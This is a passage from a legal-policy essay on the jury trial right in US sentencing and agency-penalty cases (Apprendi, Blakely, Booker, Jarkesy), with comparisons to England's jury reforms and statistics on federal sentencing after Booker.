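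In the agency cases, history partly supports *Jarkesy*. Courts of law tried fraud before the founding, and fraud between private people falls outside Roberts's list of public rights. But the 1909 fines on the steamship company show that the Court had accepted some punishment by officials long before *Atlas Roofing*. Where Congress could draw the line in 1791 is still a matter of inference, and Roberts's main precedents in the FCC ruling dated only from the twentieth century.

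### Judges' dislike of the guidelines

A less flattering explanation is that judges wanted their sentencing power back. The guidelines had turned the federal trial judge "from policy-maker to fact-finder", as Klein puts it, because the Sentencing Commission had decided in advance how much each fact should affect a sentence. She cites a 1996 Federal Judicial Center survey in which more than two-thirds of federal judges wanted to scrap the guidelines.

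Congress then made the guidelines stricter. In 1996 the Supreme Court had told appeals courts to defer to trial judges who departed from the guideline range. Congress overrode that decision in April 2003 with the PROTECT Act, a law about crimes against children. Representative Tom Feeney's amendment to it addressed what he called "the serious problem of downward departures", meaning sentences below the range. The amendment made several changes:

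- Appeals courts had to review every departure afresh, without deferring to the trial judge.
- In cases involving child victims, sexual abuse or obscenity, judges effectively lost nine grounds for going below the range.
- The Commission had to reduce downward departures substantially, and could not create new grounds for them for two years.
- The Attorney General had to report each downward departure to Congress within 15 days, with the judge's name, or else explain within 90 days how prosecutors would oppose unsupported ones.
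- The Commission, which had needed at least three judges among its seven voting members, could now have no more than three.

Chief Justice Rehnquist warned a senator that the amendment would "do serious harm to the basic structure" of the guidelines system. Justice Kennedy said publicly that prison sentences were too long and the guidelines needed reconsidering. Both then voted for the *Booker* remedy, which also removed the requirement of fresh review. Klein thinks the Court used the jury right as "perfect cover for a judicial revolt" against Congress. Bowman writes more generally that the struggle between the branches tempted the Court to interpret the Constitution "in institutional self-defense".

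Klein's explanation cannot account for how the line of cases began, because *Jones* and *Apprendi* came before the PROTECT Act. *Blakely* came after it but concerned Washington State's guidelines, which the Act did not affect, and was decided by the same five-justice majority as *Apprendi*. Judges also had little reason to care who found the facts. If the law added ten years for a quantity of drugs, the judge had to add them whether she or a jury found the quantity. Klein makes this point herself, noting that judges had not objected in 1995 when the Court gave juries another question that judges had been deciding. Her explanation applies instead to the *Booker* remedy.

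Even there, the votes fit that explanation poorly. Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy and Breyer first voted to keep the guidelines binding on trial judges. They chose the advisory system only after losing that vote, when the alternative was a larger role for juries. Ginsburg was the only justice in both majorities. Klein speculates that Breyer may have persuaded her that his guidelines would not survive jury fact-finding, or that she may have wanted judges to have discretion for reasons unrelated to the jury.

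Klein, who credits the Yale professor Kate Stith with the count, lists four earlier attempts by Breyer to get advisory guidelines: as a Senate lawyer, as a member of the first Commission, as an appeals judge, and as a justice in the 1996 case on departures. In *Harris* he admitted that he could not "easily distinguish" mandatory minimums from *Apprendi* as a matter of logic, but he voted against extending the rule because he feared the consequences. Klein and Jordan Steiker concluded that he was protecting the guidelines, which could hardly have survived if *Harris* had gone the other way. His vote in *Alleyne* in 2013 supports their conclusion. By then the guidelines were advisory and no longer at risk, and he supplied the fifth vote to have juries find the facts that trigger mandatory minimums.

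That suggests he cared more about saving the guidelines than about freeing judges in general. He had helped write the guidelines and could reasonably have believed they were good policy, so it is hard to separate his interest from his judgment. The other three justices who dissented in *Apprendi* had no comparable personal stake, and Supreme Court justices don't sentence anyone.

### The campaign against agency penalties

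Opposition to agency power plausibly explains *Jarkesy*, though it had little to do with *Apprendi*. After the Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC use its own tribunals in more cases, many more defendants could complain that the agency accusing them had also chosen a tribunal without a jury. Those complaints gave opponents of agency adjudication a stronger case than the $600 fine over a roof opening in *Atlas Roofing* had.

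Briefs from business groups show who hoped to benefit from rulings against agencies, but they are weak evidence of why the justices voted as they did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American companies, filed its sixth brief in the FCC cases in February 2026, together with a coalition of allies. It argued that the FCC could not satisfy the Seventh Amendment by pointing to a jury trial in some future collection suit. The Court rejected that argument.

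The briefs in *Booker* came from a more varied group. Organisations of defence lawyers and public defenders supported the defendants because they believed the *Apprendi* rule helped their clients. The defendants also had support from Families Against Mandatory Minimums and the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative group that usually argues for business. The Sentencing Commission supported the government, as did Senators Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, both Democrats. Hatch and Kennedy had co-sponsored the 1984 sentencing law.

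The justices' votes show a similar difference between the criminal and agency cases. In *Apprendi*, two of the Court's most conservative members joined three of its more liberal ones. In *Jarkesy*, all six justices appointed by Republican presidents voted against the SEC, and all three appointed by Democrats voted for it. Individual justices' votes in *Jarkesy* and *Erlinger* are especially useful to compare because the Court decided the two cases six days apart in June 2024.

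| | Jury required in *Jarkesy* | No jury required in *Jarkesy* |
|---|---|---|
| **Jury required in *Erlinger*** | Roberts, Thomas, Gorsuch, Barrett | Sotomayor, Kagan |
| **No jury required in *Erlinger*** | Alito, Kavanaugh | Jackson |

Four justices, shown in the top right and bottom left of the table, supported a jury in one case but not the other, so a general view of juries cannot have settled both for them. Sotomayor and Kagan wanted a jury for a man facing extra years in prison but not for a fund manager facing an SEC fine. Alito and Kavanaugh took the opposite view in each case.

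This is not necessarily inconsistent, since the two cases involved different amendments and precedents, and one can think that prison calls for more protection than a fine. Still, a justice's attitude to agencies seems to predict the votes in *Jarkesy* better than concern for juries does. Gorsuch's separate opinion supports this reading, since adding a jury to the SEC's hearings would not have satisfied him.

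The FCC ruling weakens the case that hostility to agencies explains everything. Five of the six justices who had ruled against the SEC voted for the FCC, and Thomas agreed with them about how the law should work in future. But the FCC kept its procedure only because its orders bind nobody until a jury trial has been available. Justices who distrust agencies and justices who wanted Congress's statute to survive could both accept that, so the lopsided vote doesn't mean they had resolved their disagreement in *Jarkesy*.

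### Why English defendants could not bring these cases

The justices also needed a way to act on these motives. The US Constitution guarantees jury trial, and ordinary legislation cannot override that guarantee. A person who has lost years of liberty or a large sum of money has good reason to enforce the right, and a criminal defendant who can't afford a lawyer gets one at public expense. A court can then reverse the government's action, as happened with Blakely's 90-month sentence. But although *Booker* applied to every case still on direct appeal, appeals courts could leave a sentence in place if the defendant had raised the issue too late or the error had made no difference.

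England and Wales have juries but no constitutional right of this kind. Parliament can narrow jury trial by ordinary statute, and no court can strike it down. Serious cases go to the Crown Court, where juries sit, and minor ones go to magistrates, who are mostly volunteers and sit without a jury. "Either-way" offences fall between the two, and either court can hear them, but at present a defendant accused of one can insist on a jury.

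In November 2025 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, proposed to remove juries from most criminal cases and keep them for crimes such as murder, rape and manslaughter, according to Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026). The narrower plan that reached Parliament would also have kept juries for either-way offences likely to bring more than three years in prison, as LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials* describes, while a single judge would have tried the other Crown Court cases. An independent review by Sir Brian Leveson had recommended that a judge sit with two magistrates in such cases, according to JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposed the plan. Rutherford, in *Jury trials are still under threat*, puts the cut at nearly half of all jury trials.

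Ministers wanted to reduce a backlog of nearly 81,000 Crown Court cases, almost a third of which had been waiting at least a year. The House of Commons gave the Courts and Tribunals Bill its initial approval early in 2026. But lawyers and some of the government's own MPs objected, and in June the Commons Justice Committee said the government should have produced firmer evidence that trials without juries would save time.

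Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, also had doubts about judge-only trials. On October 4, 2026, his Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, dropped them except in long and technical fraud and financial cases. The Ministry of Justice published the announcement as *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Even in fraud cases the change may be modest, because the Bar Council, which represents barristers, says in Barrister Magazine's *‘Justice prevails’* that the law already allows applications for a trial without a jury. The Commons passed the amended Bill later in October. By November it was in the House of Lords, where JUSTICE was briefing members for the report stage, one of the last stages before a Bill becomes law.

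In *Blakely*, O'Connor trusted voters to stop legislatures that went too far. The English retreat gives her some support, because political pressure saved thousands of jury trials without any lawsuit. The pressure worked partly because the backlog plan was easy to understand and a new prime minister could abandon his predecessor's policy at little political risk. A technical change to a sentencing table would probably attract far less attention.

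The rest of the Bill fits Scalia's worry that governments find juries inconvenient. Defendants would lose the right to choose a jury for either-way offences. Magistrates could impose sentences of up to 18 months, and perhaps 24 later, compared with 12 now. Anyone they convicted would need permission to appeal to the Crown Court, instead of having an automatic right to a complete rehearing there. Rutherford cites a government estimate that the first two changes would move 5,500 jury trials to the magistrates' courts. The Ministry of Justice defends ending the choice by saying that some defendants choose a jury to "game the system". The Bar Council says that women, older people and Black and mixed-race people choose juries more often than others.

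An American legislature could not do the same. The Supreme Court lets states try petty offences without juries, but generally not crimes that carry more than six months in prison. An American facing 18 months could refuse to be tried by a judge alone, and if the judge went ahead anyway, an appeals court would have to throw out the conviction. Under the Bill, an English defendant facing the same sentence could ask for a jury, but the magistrates would decide whether to grant one.

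## What states did, and how many juries sat

Justice O'Connor predicted in her *Blakely* dissent that the ruling would give judges more power over sentencing. A legislature that wanted binding guidelines would now have to pay for prosecutors to charge aggravating facts and prove them to juries. She thought states might pay some of that cost, but "simple economics" would stop them from paying all of it. They would trim or drop their guidelines, and judges would regain the discretion they had before the reforms of the 1980s.

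Scalia cited Kansas as a counterexample. After the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's sentencing guidelines procedure in 2001, the legislature kept the binding ranges and had juries find the aggravating facts. Justice Breyer pointed out that one state is weak evidence, though O'Connor could name no state that had dropped its binding ranges instead.

The justices in *Blakely* also argued about plea bargaining. Breyer relied on Stephanos Bibas, a law professor and former prosecutor, who thought *Apprendi* would hurt most of the people it was meant to protect. Nearly all defendants plead guilty, so the sentencing hearing is the only real hearing they are likely to get. If drug quantity becomes an element of the crime, a defendant concedes it in his plea and loses the chance to dispute it before a judge. Prosecutors would also have more elements to bargain with.

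Klein and Nancy King, also law professors, answered that prosecutors had held every one of these bargaining chips before *Apprendi*. Scalia quoted them and added that a defendant can threaten to contest any element a prosecutor can threaten to charge, and make the state prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. He also noted that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had supported Blakely, and doubted that it had been tricked into taking the wrong side.

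The hearing that Bibas wanted to save was less of a loss because a judge there could add years to a sentence on a 51 per cent probability. Scalia's reply assumes that the threat to go to trial is credible, but it may not be for a defendant who expects a much longer sentence if he loses.

### States that gave the facts to juries

In *Finding the Jury*, Stemen and Wilhelm (2005) followed the 13 states whose sentencing systems *Blakely* most clearly threatened. Eight of them changed their laws in their 2005 legislative sessions. Six (Alaska, Arizona, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Washington) kept binding sentences and had juries find the aggravating facts. The other two, Tennessee and Indiana, made their recommended sentences advisory.

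The six had a model in Kansas, whose procedure Wool and Stemen (2004), in *Aggravated Sentencing*, describe:

1. A prosecutor who wants a sentence above the range files a motion 30 days before trial.
2. The judge decides whether the jury should hear the evidence for the aggravating fact during the trial or at a separate hearing after a conviction.
3. The jurors must agree unanimously that the prosecution has proved the fact beyond a reasonable doubt.
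4. If they do, the judge may go above the range but does not have to.

The separate hearing meets O'Connor's objection about prejudicial facts. Kansas defence lawyers' only complaint about the procedure was that a judge might let such facts into the main trial. By 2004 this seemed not to have happened.

A separate hearing is burdensome, though. King and Klein (2004), in *Beyond Blakely*, thought it would amount to a second trial, with the usual rules on jury selection and evidence. Prosecutors could no longer rely on hearsay in a probation officer's report. The jurors would find the facts without knowing how many months depended on them, because the guidelines would still determine how much each fact affected the sentence.

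Kansas could manage this because it needed so few hearings. In the four years before the new procedure, at most 24 jury-trial cases, presumably per year, led to a sentence above the range. A defendant who turns down a plea bargain and loses at trial usually faces a heavier sentence already, so prosecutors rarely had reason to ask for more. Kansas judges also had wide power to impose long total sentences by making terms consecutive, which required no additional jury findings.

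Above-range sentences were rare in the states that copied Kansas, too. Washington imposed 841 in 2004, or 3 per cent of all its sentences. Stemen and Wilhelm put the share at 6 to 8 per cent in Minnesota, North Carolina and Oregon. They may have counted only a narrower group of cases, since the ruling would have affected only about 358 of Minnesota's 14,492 felony sentences in 2003. By contrast, more than half of federal sentences included an increase based on a judge's finding. That difference helps explain why Breyer thought jury findings unworkable for the federal guidelines while state officials adopted them within a year.

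Washington's legislators passed the jury bill over a rival bill that would have kept the guidelines table but let judges exceed the ranges without finding any facts, which was essentially the *Booker* remedy. In North Carolina, each cell of the table contains a mitigated, a presumptive and an aggravated range. Before *Blakely*, a judge could use the aggravated range if he or she thought an aggravating factor was more likely than not. Under the 2005 law, the judge needs a jury's finding or the defendant's admission to use that range.

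Two of the six states also gave judges more discretion. Alaska replaced its single presumptive term for each group of offences with a range. Minnesota widened its existing ranges, partly so that courts would need juries less often. Judges in both states could then impose, on the verdict alone, some sentences that had previously required a finding. These states kept their guidelines, contrary to O'Connor's prediction, but she was partly right that they would reduce the need for juries by trusting judges more.

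### States that loosened the limits on judges

In Tennessee and Indiana, judges seem to have given most defendants more than the presumptive sentence. Tennessee's law almost guaranteed this. For all but the most serious class of felonies, the presumptive sentence was the lowest term in the range, so a judge needed an extra finding to add even one month. A task force appointed by the governor warned that jury findings would take up jurors' time, lengthen trials and burden both prosecutors and public defenders. The legislature responded to these burdens, which were of the kind O'Connor had described, by accepting the task force's proposal for advisory guidelines.

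Indiana's Senate passed a bill to have juries find aggravating facts, but a House committee rewrote it to make the recommended terms advisory, and the governor signed that version. Judges could then exceed those terms, up to the statutory maximum, without a finding of fact.

Ohio law required a judge to impose the shortest prison term unless the judge found that it would "demean the seriousness" of the crime or fail to protect the public. These findings are closer to opinions about a sentence than to facts about what happened, and it is hard to imagine a jury trial about them. Wool (2005), in *Beyond Blakely*, nevertheless read *Booker* as a warning that a state might have to submit even such general findings to a jury if a longer sentence depended on them. He added that states did not have to copy the federal remedy, because it rested on what Congress had wanted, not on the Constitution.

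The Ohio Supreme Court adopted much the same remedy anyway in *State v. Foster* (2006), striking out the required findings and leaving judges free to choose any term within the statutory range. New Jersey's highest court had already removed that state's presumptive terms in 2005. In 2011 Ohio's legislature brought back required findings for consecutive sentences, which the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ice* allowed judges to make themselves.

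Stemen and Wilhelm explain the split between states mainly by practicality. Where above-range sentences were rare, legislatures added juries, and where they were common, legislatures gave judges more discretion. They also noticed that Indiana, Tennessee and Colorado, where legislators considered both approaches and passed neither, all lacked a strong sentencing commission. Minnesota's commission, by contrast, reported to the governor within six weeks of *Blakely* and later drafted the changes that went to the legislature. There are too few states to separate the two explanations, and a commission's monitoring of above-range sentences may itself be the reason they are rare.

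### California changes its mind

California took much longer to settle on an answer. Its law set three possible terms for most felonies, and the judge had to impose the middle one unless he found aggravating or mitigating facts. In 2005 the state's supreme court held that *Blakely* did not affect this system. The US Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *Cunningham v. California* (2007).

A jury convicted John Cunningham of sexually abusing a child, a crime punishable by 6, 12 or 16 years in prison. The judge found six aggravating facts, including the victim's particular vulnerability, and imposed 16 years. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the verdict allowed at most 12 years, so the last four depended on facts no jury had found. She added that California could either have juries find such facts or let judges choose freely within a range.

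Within little more than two months, California's legislature chose to give judges more discretion. The new law kept the three terms but removed the presumption in favour of the middle one, so a judge could now give someone like Cunningham 16 years for exactly the reasons the Supreme Court had just rejected. Legislators meant the law to be temporary but kept renewing it for more than a decade. During those years, California was the best evidence for O'Connor's prediction.

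California then reversed course. Since January 2022, a judge may impose the upper term only if the defendant has admitted the aggravating facts or a jury has found them beyond a reasonable doubt, though a judge can find them if the defendant has waived a jury. A defendant can usually ask for a separate trial of these facts, and judges may still take prior convictions from certified court records. The Constitution did not require any of this, since the 2007 law had satisfied *Cunningham*. Scalia had expected legislatures to prefer juries to unrestrained judges. California eventually did, but it took 17 years after *Blakely*, so it is hard to give his opinion much of the credit.

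In *People v. Lynch* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that the new law requires proof of every aggravating fact the judge relies on to justify the upper term. Under the older law, one properly established aggravating fact was enough to allow the upper term, and the judge could then weigh others that he had found himself. Under *Lynch*, if a judge relied on unproved facts, an appeals court must order a new sentencing unless it is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that a jury would have found them all. It is difficult to be sure about a fact like particular vulnerability, which depends on a comparison with other victims whom the jurors know nothing about.

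### How far advisory guidelines restrain judges

O'Connor's warning mattered only if judges who were free to ignore guidelines would do so. In *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely* (2006), Pfaff tested whether they would, using data from state courts. He examined how much sentence lengths varied within a category of crime, and how that variation changed after a state adopted guidelines. He compared three states with advisory guidelines and five with binding ones, using six states with neither as a control group. The table gives the estimated reduction in variation.

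| Crimes | Advisory guidelines | Binding guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 9 to 35% | 10 to 57% |
| Property | Up to 21% | 13 to 54% |
| Drug | 3 to 31% | 22 to 65% |

Binding and advisory guidelines also both seemed to reduce the influence of a defendant's race and sex on the sentence. Binding guidelines usually reduced it more, but in several comparisons advisory guidelines reduced it at least half as much.

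Pfaff suggests several reasons judges might follow guidelines that nobody enforces. A judge who wants to be consistent may not know what other judges do, and can learn this from a published range. Judges also know that if they ignore the guidelines, the legislature can make them binding. Some judges also have their careers to consider. In Virginia, which has advisory guidelines, the legislature appoints judges and decides whether to keep them.

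Others were more pessimistic. Michael Tonry, a leading sentencing scholar, wrote in 1996 that advisory guidelines typically had little or no demonstrable effect. A 2006 draft of the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for states to adopt, called them a failure compared with binding ones. Pfaff's numbers are better evidence than either judgment, but the ranges are wide and three states is a small group. States also choose whether to adopt guidelines, and sentences in a state already worried about inconsistent judges may become more consistent for other reasons. And if prosecutors charge similar offenders with different crimes, sentences can look consistent for each crime even though those offenders are treated very differently.

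His results are also hard to apply to Tennessee or Indiana, because he measured what happened when states first adopted guidelines, whereas these two states relaxed sentences that had been binding. Judges used to binding terms might keep to them out of habit, which would make advisory guidelines look better for a while than his estimates suggest. Or they might resent the old limits and depart from them more often. His study cannot show which happened, but it suggests that O'Connor's fear that the reforms were "all but lost" was exaggerated, even for the states that took the route she predicted.

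### Guilty pleas and waivers

None of these reforms brought many jurors into court. In 2000, according to Wool and Stemen, 95 per cent of state felony convictions followed a guilty plea, 3 per cent a jury trial and 2 per cent a trial before a judge alone. In *Blakely*, Breyer cited a slightly different count, of felony defendants, that put the share of pleas at 91 per cent in 1996. In the federal courts, about 7 per cent of defendants went to trial in 1998 and about 2 per cent in 2022. Most of the rest pleaded guilty, and prosecutors or judges dismissed the remaining cases.

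The legal right to a jury expanded while trials became rarer. Pleas were already becoming more common before *Apprendi* and *Blakely*, so the decline does not mean that either decision reduced the number of trials.

The rulings fit easily into plea bargaining because a defendant can waive the right they created. When he pleads guilty, he and the prosecutor can deal with an aggravating fact in one of three ways:

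- The prosecutor agrees not to pursue the fact, and the ordinary range applies.
- The defendant admits the fact, and the judge may go above the range because of it.
- The defendant agrees to let the judge decide whether the fact is true.

Under the new rule, a prosecutor who wanted more than 53 months in Blakely's case would have had to make the cruelty part of the plea deal, perhaps by refusing to drop the first-degree charge unless Blakely admitted the cruelty or agreed to let a judge decide it. Blakely could then have asked for something in return.

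The judge also can no longer upset the bargain by finding the cruelty himself, as Blakely's judge did. Breyer objected to this limit in *Booker*, but it protects a defendant who wants the state to keep its side of the bargain.

Waivers can also undo most of the reform. Scalia wrote that states could offer judicial fact-finding "as a matter of course" to everyone who pleads guilty. If prosecutors put the waiver in every plea agreement, judges again find the facts at sentencing, though now with the defendant's consent. Scalia saw this as harmless because defendants can refuse to sign. Breyer worried more about states that would refuse to offer waivers and make defendants either admit or contest every element of a complicated crime.

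### How many juries decided aggravating facts

Wool and Stemen interviewed Kansas judges and lawyers, who said that prosecutors seldom used the new jury procedure and that it added little work. A rough calculation suggests that few juries sat in Washington either. If the state held jury trials at the national average rate of 3 per cent, about 25 of the 841 people it sentenced above the range in 2004 would have had one. The real number could be higher, because people accused of the worst crimes may be more likely to go to trial and to be sentenced above the range. The number would still be small for a state that passes about 28,000 sentences a year.

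A count like this shows little about whether the ruling helped defendants, because the statistics record a guilty plea the same way whether the ruling made the bargain better or worse. Suppose a prosecutor thinks she could probably convince a judge that a robber led his gang, but doubts she could prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Before *Blakely*, she would have raised it at sentencing. After the ruling, she may drop it in exchange for a guilty plea, and the robber serves a shorter sentence without a jury trial. Another prosecutor may threaten to prove the same fact at trial and frighten a defendant into a worse bargain.

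Comparing the number of above-range sentences before and after *Blakely* has a similar weakness. A fall might mean prosecutors could not prove aggravating facts to the higher standard, or that they no longer thought it worth trying. In Minnesota and Alaska, it might mean the wider ranges now covered some of those sentences. To measure the effect of the jury requirement, a researcher would need to compare cases with equally strong evidence under both systems, but plea records rarely show how strong the evidence was.

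Bibas and Klein, who had been opponents in the plea-bargaining dispute, reported in *The Sixth Amendment and Criminal Sentencing* (2008) that state prosecutors had also learned to avoid juries by stacking charges. Each additional conviction raises the total sentence available without any aggravating fact. Blakely, for example, had also pleaded guilty to an assault, and his 14-month sentence for it ran at the same time as his kidnapping sentence. If the two had run one after the other, his 53 months could have become 67, and since *Ice* the Constitution has not required a jury for that step.

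Bibas and Klein expected federal defendants to gain bargaining power because they thought *Rita*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* had freed judges to give lower sentences than prosecutors wanted, which made prosecutors' threats less believable. If they were right, the line of cases that began by protecting juries helped federal defendants mostly by giving discretion back to judges.

Scalia's point that the Sixth Amendment requires no particular number of jury trials is hard to dispute as a statement of law, since people can decline to use most of their rights without losing them. But Breyer also made a strong point when he replied that he could not see how the Constitution could require a sentencing system that works only if hardly anyone uses their right to a jury. If all 841 people whom Washington sentenced above the range in 2004 had insisted on a jury, the state would have needed roughly twice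 as many jury trials as it probably held that year.

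## What happened to sentences after Booker

Justice Breyer conceded in *Booker* that advisory guidelines would make sentences less uniform, but he expected appeals courts to "iron out" many of the differences. Researchers have since used federal sentencing records to study how often judges follow the guidelines, how much sentences depend on the judge, and whether Black defendants fare worse than white ones.

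### How often judges stayed within the range

The Sentencing Commission sorts sentences into four groups: within the guideline range, above it, below it at the prosecutor's request, and below it for some other reason. Prosecutors often request a lower sentence because the defendant helped them convict someone else. In immigration cases, they also request one under fast-track programmes, which reward quick guilty pleas. Granting such a request shows little disagreement with the guidelines, so the last group is the best measure of how judges use their own discretion.

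The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker* (2012) divides the years from 1996 to 2011 into periods, split at the main changes in the law. The table shows the share of drug trafficking and firearms sentences within the guideline range in each period. The last row comes from the Commission's annual figures for fiscal 2025, which classify crimes slightly differently.

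| Period | Drug trafficking | Firearms |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 to April 2003, deferential appeals | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| May 2003 to June 2004, PROTECT Act | 63.3% | 79.7% |
| January 2005 to December 2007, after *Booker* | 53.7% | 70.6% |
| December 2007 to September 2011, after *Gall* | 47.8% | 62.9% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 29.0% | 50.0% |

The size of *Booker*'s effect depends heavily on the period used for comparison. The share of drug sentences within the guideline range fell by almost ten percentage points from the PROTECT Act period, but that period lasted only about fourteen months and was unusually strict. The share was only two points lower than in the seven years before that period. The larger departure from earlier practice came after *Gall*, in which the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer to trial judges' sentences.

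The share of drug sentences that judges lowered without a request from the prosecutor rose from 4.7 per cent under the PROTECT Act to 11.7 per cent after *Booker* and 17.6 per cent after *Gall*. The figure for the period before the Act, 14.2 per cent, is not comparable because until 2003 the U.S. Sentencing Commission credited judges with many reductions that prosecutors had wanted. According to the Commission's *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012), the reasons given for about 40 per cent of the reductions it had attributed to judges in fiscal 2001 included some benefit to the government.

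For all federal crimes together, the figures have changed surprisingly little since the years after *Gall*.

| Sentence | December 2007 to September 2011 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 53.9% | 51.5% |
| Below it at the prosecutor's request | 26.8% | 25.2% |
| Below it for another reason | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Above it | 1.9% | 4.8% |

This stability is misleading because the mix of cases changed. Immigration cases rose from 29 per cent of the total in the earlier period to 38 per cent in fiscal 2025. That year, judges sentenced 70 per cent of immigration defendants within the range, but only about 40 per cent of other defendants. The national share fell to 41.9 per cent in 2022 and then recovered, probably in part because of the growth in immigration cases.

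Some of the reductions in the second row, which prosecutors requested, may also reflect judges' freedom. The judge still has to grant the request, and a prosecutor who expects a lenient sentence may agree to one in a plea bargain.

Average sentence length changed much less than the share of sentences within the guideline range. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the average was 53 months under the PROTECT Act, 54 after *Booker* and 49 after *Gall*. Part of the drop after *Gall* came from the growing number of immigration cases, which usually bring shorter sentences. Judges went below the range on their own initiative more often after *Booker*, but in every period the average reduction was about 40 per cent of the range's minimum.

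The guidelines also continued to raise sentences where Congress and the Commission had increased penalties. For child pornography crimes other than production, the average minimum of the guideline range rose from 36 months before the PROTECT Act to 115 after *Gall*. Judges objected to this guideline more than to most, and by the last period they were lowering sentences on their own initiative (44.0 per cent of cases) more often than they were staying within the range (41.1 per cent). The average sentence still rose from 34 months to 93. Judges who rejected the recommended sentence still seem to have used it as their starting point, much as Justice Sotomayor assumed in *Peugh*.

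### How much the judge matters

Differences between districts are a poor measure of differences between judges. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced 76.4 per cent of defendants within the guideline range in western Texas and 11.8 per cent in northern California. Judges in the two districts may well think differently about punishment, but western Texas also handles a great many immigration cases, and prosecutors in the two districts bargain differently.

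Assigning cases to judges at random largely solves this problem. Many federal courthouses assign criminal cases this way, so over several hundred cases each judge should receive a similar mix of crimes, criminal records and prosecutors. If one judge's sentences then average 45 months and a colleague's average 55, the most likely explanation is that the judges sentence differently. Researchers still have to check that the difference is larger than chance would produce, since a judge with few cases may happen to draw several serious ones.

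The method probably understates disagreement between judges. A judge who is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters can have the same average sentence as a colleague with the opposite views, although it would matter a great deal to a defendant which of them he got. The method also cannot show which judge is right.

For years the main obstacle to comparing judges was that the records available to researchers generally didn't identify them. Boston's federal court was an exception because it made the necessary sentencing documents public, WBUR (2010) reported. Ryan Scott, a law professor at Indiana University, used those documents to measure how strongly a defendant's sentence depended on which of the court's judges imposed it. This "judge effect" more than doubled after *Booker*, *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, according to *Federal Sentencing after Booker on SCOTUS Blog* (2010).

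Boston might have been unusual. The first national study, Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. Her data came partly from a research centre at Syracuse University that had compiled the records of more than 800 judges. Relying again on random assignment, Yang found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. She traced part of the increase to judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines and followed them less closely.

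The doubling does not show how large the differences between judges were to begin with. The crime and the defendant's record still explain far more of a sentence than the judge's identity does. But being assigned one judge rather than another can add months to a defendant's time in prison for reasons unrelated to what he did, and reducing such chance differences was a main purpose of the 1984 reform.

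Neither researcher had an ideal control group, because *Booker* applied to every federal court on the same day. Other things also changed in the following years, including the penalties for crack. The PROTECT Act helps separate the effect of the law from other changes because it moved the law in the opposite direction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission compared how often judges lowered sentences on their own initiative. In two-thirds of districts, judges differed least while the Act was in force and most after *Gall*. A steady trend unrelated to the law would not easily explain why judges differed least when Congress controlled them most tightly.

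The U.S. Sentencing Commission's comparison also had a weakness, because judges in one district may sit in different courthouses and hear different kinds of cases. Its later report, *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), makes a better comparison, among judges in the same city. It covers 30 cities from 2005 to 2017 and compares how far each judge's sentences were from the guideline minimum with the city average. In most of the cities, sentences came to depend more on the judge over that period.

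Appeals courts did little to make sentencing more consistent, although Breyer had hoped they would. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2012 that few defendants appealed their sentences and that the government appealed even less often. Appeals courts also reached different conclusions about similar sentences. Scalia had predicted roughly this outcome.

### The racial gap in the Commission's figures

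Random assignment of cases can show that judges differ, but it cannot by itself show whether they treat Black and white defendants alike, because race is not randomly assigned. The Commission instead uses regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap between two groups after accounting for recorded differences, such as the type of crime and the guideline range.

The Sentencing Commission reported in 2012 that Black men received sentences 5.5 per cent longer than those of comparable white men under the PROTECT Act, 15.2 per cent longer after *Booker* and 19.5 per cent longer after *Gall*. Sentences fell for both groups between the *Booker* and *Gall* periods, but fell more for white men. Black men were also at least 20 per cent less likely to receive a reduction that the prosecutor had not requested. After *Gall*, Black and white men who received such a reduction got sentences of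 about the same length. Judges therefore seem to have extended their new leniency to white defendants more often.

The Commission warned that this did not show bias. Its regression could not account for everything a judge knew, such as whether the defendant had a steady job or a history of violence. In an article defending advisory guidelines, Baron-Evans, a lawyer for federal public defenders, criticised the regression for missing and excluded variables. Other researchers got different results from similar data. For example, Ulmer, Light and Kramer found no significant effect on racial disparities in the length of sentences.

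The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced between fiscal 2017 and 2021. It puts the gap in sentence length between Black and white men at 13.4 per cent, down from 19.1 per cent in the previous five years. The Commission had also improved its method, partly by recording violence in a defendant's past, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was real.

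The more useful change was to separate the decision to imprison from the length of the term. Among people eligible for probation, Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely than white men to get it. Among people sent to prison, Black men's terms were only 4.7 per cent longer. Probation accounts for 6 per cent of federal sentences, but it counts as zero months of prison, so a difference in who gets it greatly affects comparisons of average sentences.

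The racial gap also varied with sentence length. Among sentences of up to 18 months, Black men's were 6.8 per cent longer than white men's, but among those of more than five years, they were about 1 per cent shorter. Judges' discretion therefore seems to matter most when it is a close call whether someone goes to prison at all. The Commission found larger differences by sex than by race, with women's sentences 29.2 per cent shorter than men's.

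### Prosecutors' charges and mandatory minimums

All of these estimates compare people who have already been charged and convicted, so a gap that arose before sentencing can be mistaken for one that arose at sentencing.

Suppose police catch two men with the same amount of a drug. A prosecutor charges one with a crime that carries a mandatory minimum of five years and lets the other plead guilty to a lesser crime with a guideline range of about three years. The judge gives each man the lowest sentence available. A regression that controls for the mandatory minimum and the guideline range will find no unexplained difference, because each man received the normal sentence for his charge, but one will serve about two years longer for the same conduct. If prosecutors bring the harsher charge more often against Black defendants, the regression will hide much of the resulting racial gap in sentences.

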